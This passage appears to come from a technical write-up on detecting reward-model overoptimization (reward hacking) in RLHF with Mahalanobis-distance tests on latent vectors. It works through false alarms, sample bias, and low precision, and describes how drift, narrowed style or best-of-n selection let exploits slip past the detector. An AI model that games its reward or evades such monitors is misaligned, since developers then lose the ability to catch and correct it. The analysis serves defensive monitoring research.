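Responses that look close to the SFT responses on a histogram can still cause many false alarms. With 128 latent entries, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an SFT response averages 128, and the threshold that flags 1% of SFT responses is about 168. Suppose training makes the policy's style slightly more varied, so that the variance of every entry rises by 10% and nothing else changes. Squared distances are then 10% larger on average, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold to about 153. The test now flags about 6.6% of responses, although none is overoptimized.

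This change would be hard to see in a histogram, since the typical distance rises only from about 11.3 to 11.8. But MOP rises more than sixfold, because small changes in many latent entries add up. With two entries, the same 10% increase would raise the flagged share only from 1% to 1.5%. With 128 entries and a 20% increase, the share would be about 22%.

A similar error can occur before the policy changes. The developer has to estimate the SFT mean and covariance from a limited number of responses, and the estimates fit those responses better than new ones. With 1,000 SFT responses and 128 Gaussian entries, the test would flag about 14% of new responses from the same SFT model. With 10,000 responses, it would flag about 1.4%.

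The problem is easy to overlook because the 1,000 responses used for the estimate would look normal. Their squared distances average about 128, compared with 147 for new responses. A histogram comparing their distances with those of the policy's responses would therefore show a small gap even if training had changed nothing.

A developer can estimate the mean and covariance from one set of SFT responses and choose the threshold that flags 1% of another set. This corrects for the limited sample and doesn't require the latent vectors to be Gaussian. It doesn't account for harmless changes during training, and doing so would require labelled responses from the trained policy.

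### Overoptimized outputs that look normal

Exploitation need not produce outliers either, for the same reason that improvement need not. Best-of-$n$ sampling only selects among the SFT model's own responses, yet the gold reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under the assumptions of the best-of-16 example, the detector would flag only about 3.5% of responses from a policy that matched the best of 1,000 SFT responses. The latent vectors would be nearly the same whether the selection had found better answers or answers that the reward model overrates. The detector could also miss a policy that made one of the SFT model's own mistakes more often, such as refusing needlessly.

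The threshold can miss slow drift, because every response changes a little and few cross it. Suppose all the policy's responses become more padded and move two standard deviations along one latent direction. If the latent vector has 128 entries, MOP rises from 1% to about 2%. Among 500 test responses, that means 10 flags instead of 5. Without any drift, chance would produce at least 10 flags about 3% of the time.

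Comparing averages would easily detect this drift of 2 standard deviations, because the average of 500 unchanged responses varies by only about 0.045 standard deviations in any one direction. In addition to MOP, a developer could therefore track the distance between the policy's average latent vector and the SFT model's. This check would respond just as strongly to a harmless change of style, so a large distance would justify reading some responses but not stopping the run.

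Training that narrows a policy's style can also hide an exploit, because the test is less sensitive when responses vary less. If the variance of the other 127 entries falls by 10%, an overoptimized response has to move about 7.3 standard deviations in one direction, instead of 6.4, for the test to flag it half the time.

The MOP experiments may include a mild case of overoptimization that MOP barely detected. With InfoRM alone, the policies' win rates on harmlessness prompts fell late in training, which the researchers attribute to residual reward hacking. Yet they describe MOP with InfoRM as consistently low on every dataset. MOP probably did rise somewhat, since they also report elevated MOP on harmlessness prompts with a weak IBL penalty. But a developer who set the MOP limit high enough to treat the InfoRM runs as healthy would miss the decline in win rates.

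The researchers suspect that their methods miss some reward hacking. On helpfulness prompts, where they found no explicit cases of hacking with InfoRM, adding IBL still improved win rates a little. They suggest that IBL suppressed "latent hacking tendencies", but for most models these gains were small enough that chance or a general benefit of regularization could also explain them.

### When overoptimized outputs are rare

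Even if a detector has good recall and few false positives, most of the responses it flags can still be acceptable. Suppose it catches 80% of overoptimized responses and flags 1% of acceptable ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 responses. The last column keeps recall at 80% but uses the 6.6% false positive rate from the example with slightly more varied responses.

| Share overoptimized | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Precision at a 6.6% false positive rate |
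|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 800 | 95% | 75% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 980 | 62% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7% | 1% |

Precision falls because the number of false flags hardly changes as overoptimized responses become rarer.

The share of overoptimized responses also changes during training, so a detector's precision does too. Late in a run with an ordinary reward model, many responses may be overoptimized and most flags will be right, but early in the run, when a warning would be most valuable, most flags may be wrong. An evaluation that uses only responses from the end of training will therefore overstate precision at the start.

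For the same reason, a better reward model makes the detector's flags less reliable. If InfoRM reduces the share of overoptimized responses from 20% to 2%, precision falls from 95% to 62% even though the detector hasn't changed. After improving the reward model, a developer should reconsider any action chosen when precision was higher, such as discarding every flagged response.

If 0.1% of responses are overoptimized and a detector has 7% precision, a rater would have to read about 13 flagged responses to find an overoptimized one, compared with 1,000 randomly chosen responses. The detector is therefore very useful for choosing which responses to label, but as an automatic filter it would discard about 12 good responses for every bad one.

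A developer could also require two detectors to flag the same response. If each has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, both will flag 64% of overoptimized responses and 0.01% of acceptable ones. If 0.1% of responses are overoptimized, precision would rise from 7% to 86%. But the errors may not be independent. If Mahalanobis distance and energy loss both respond to length, for instance, they could flag the same long but useful answers. The developer would have to measure how often both detectors flag an acceptable response, which again requires good labels.
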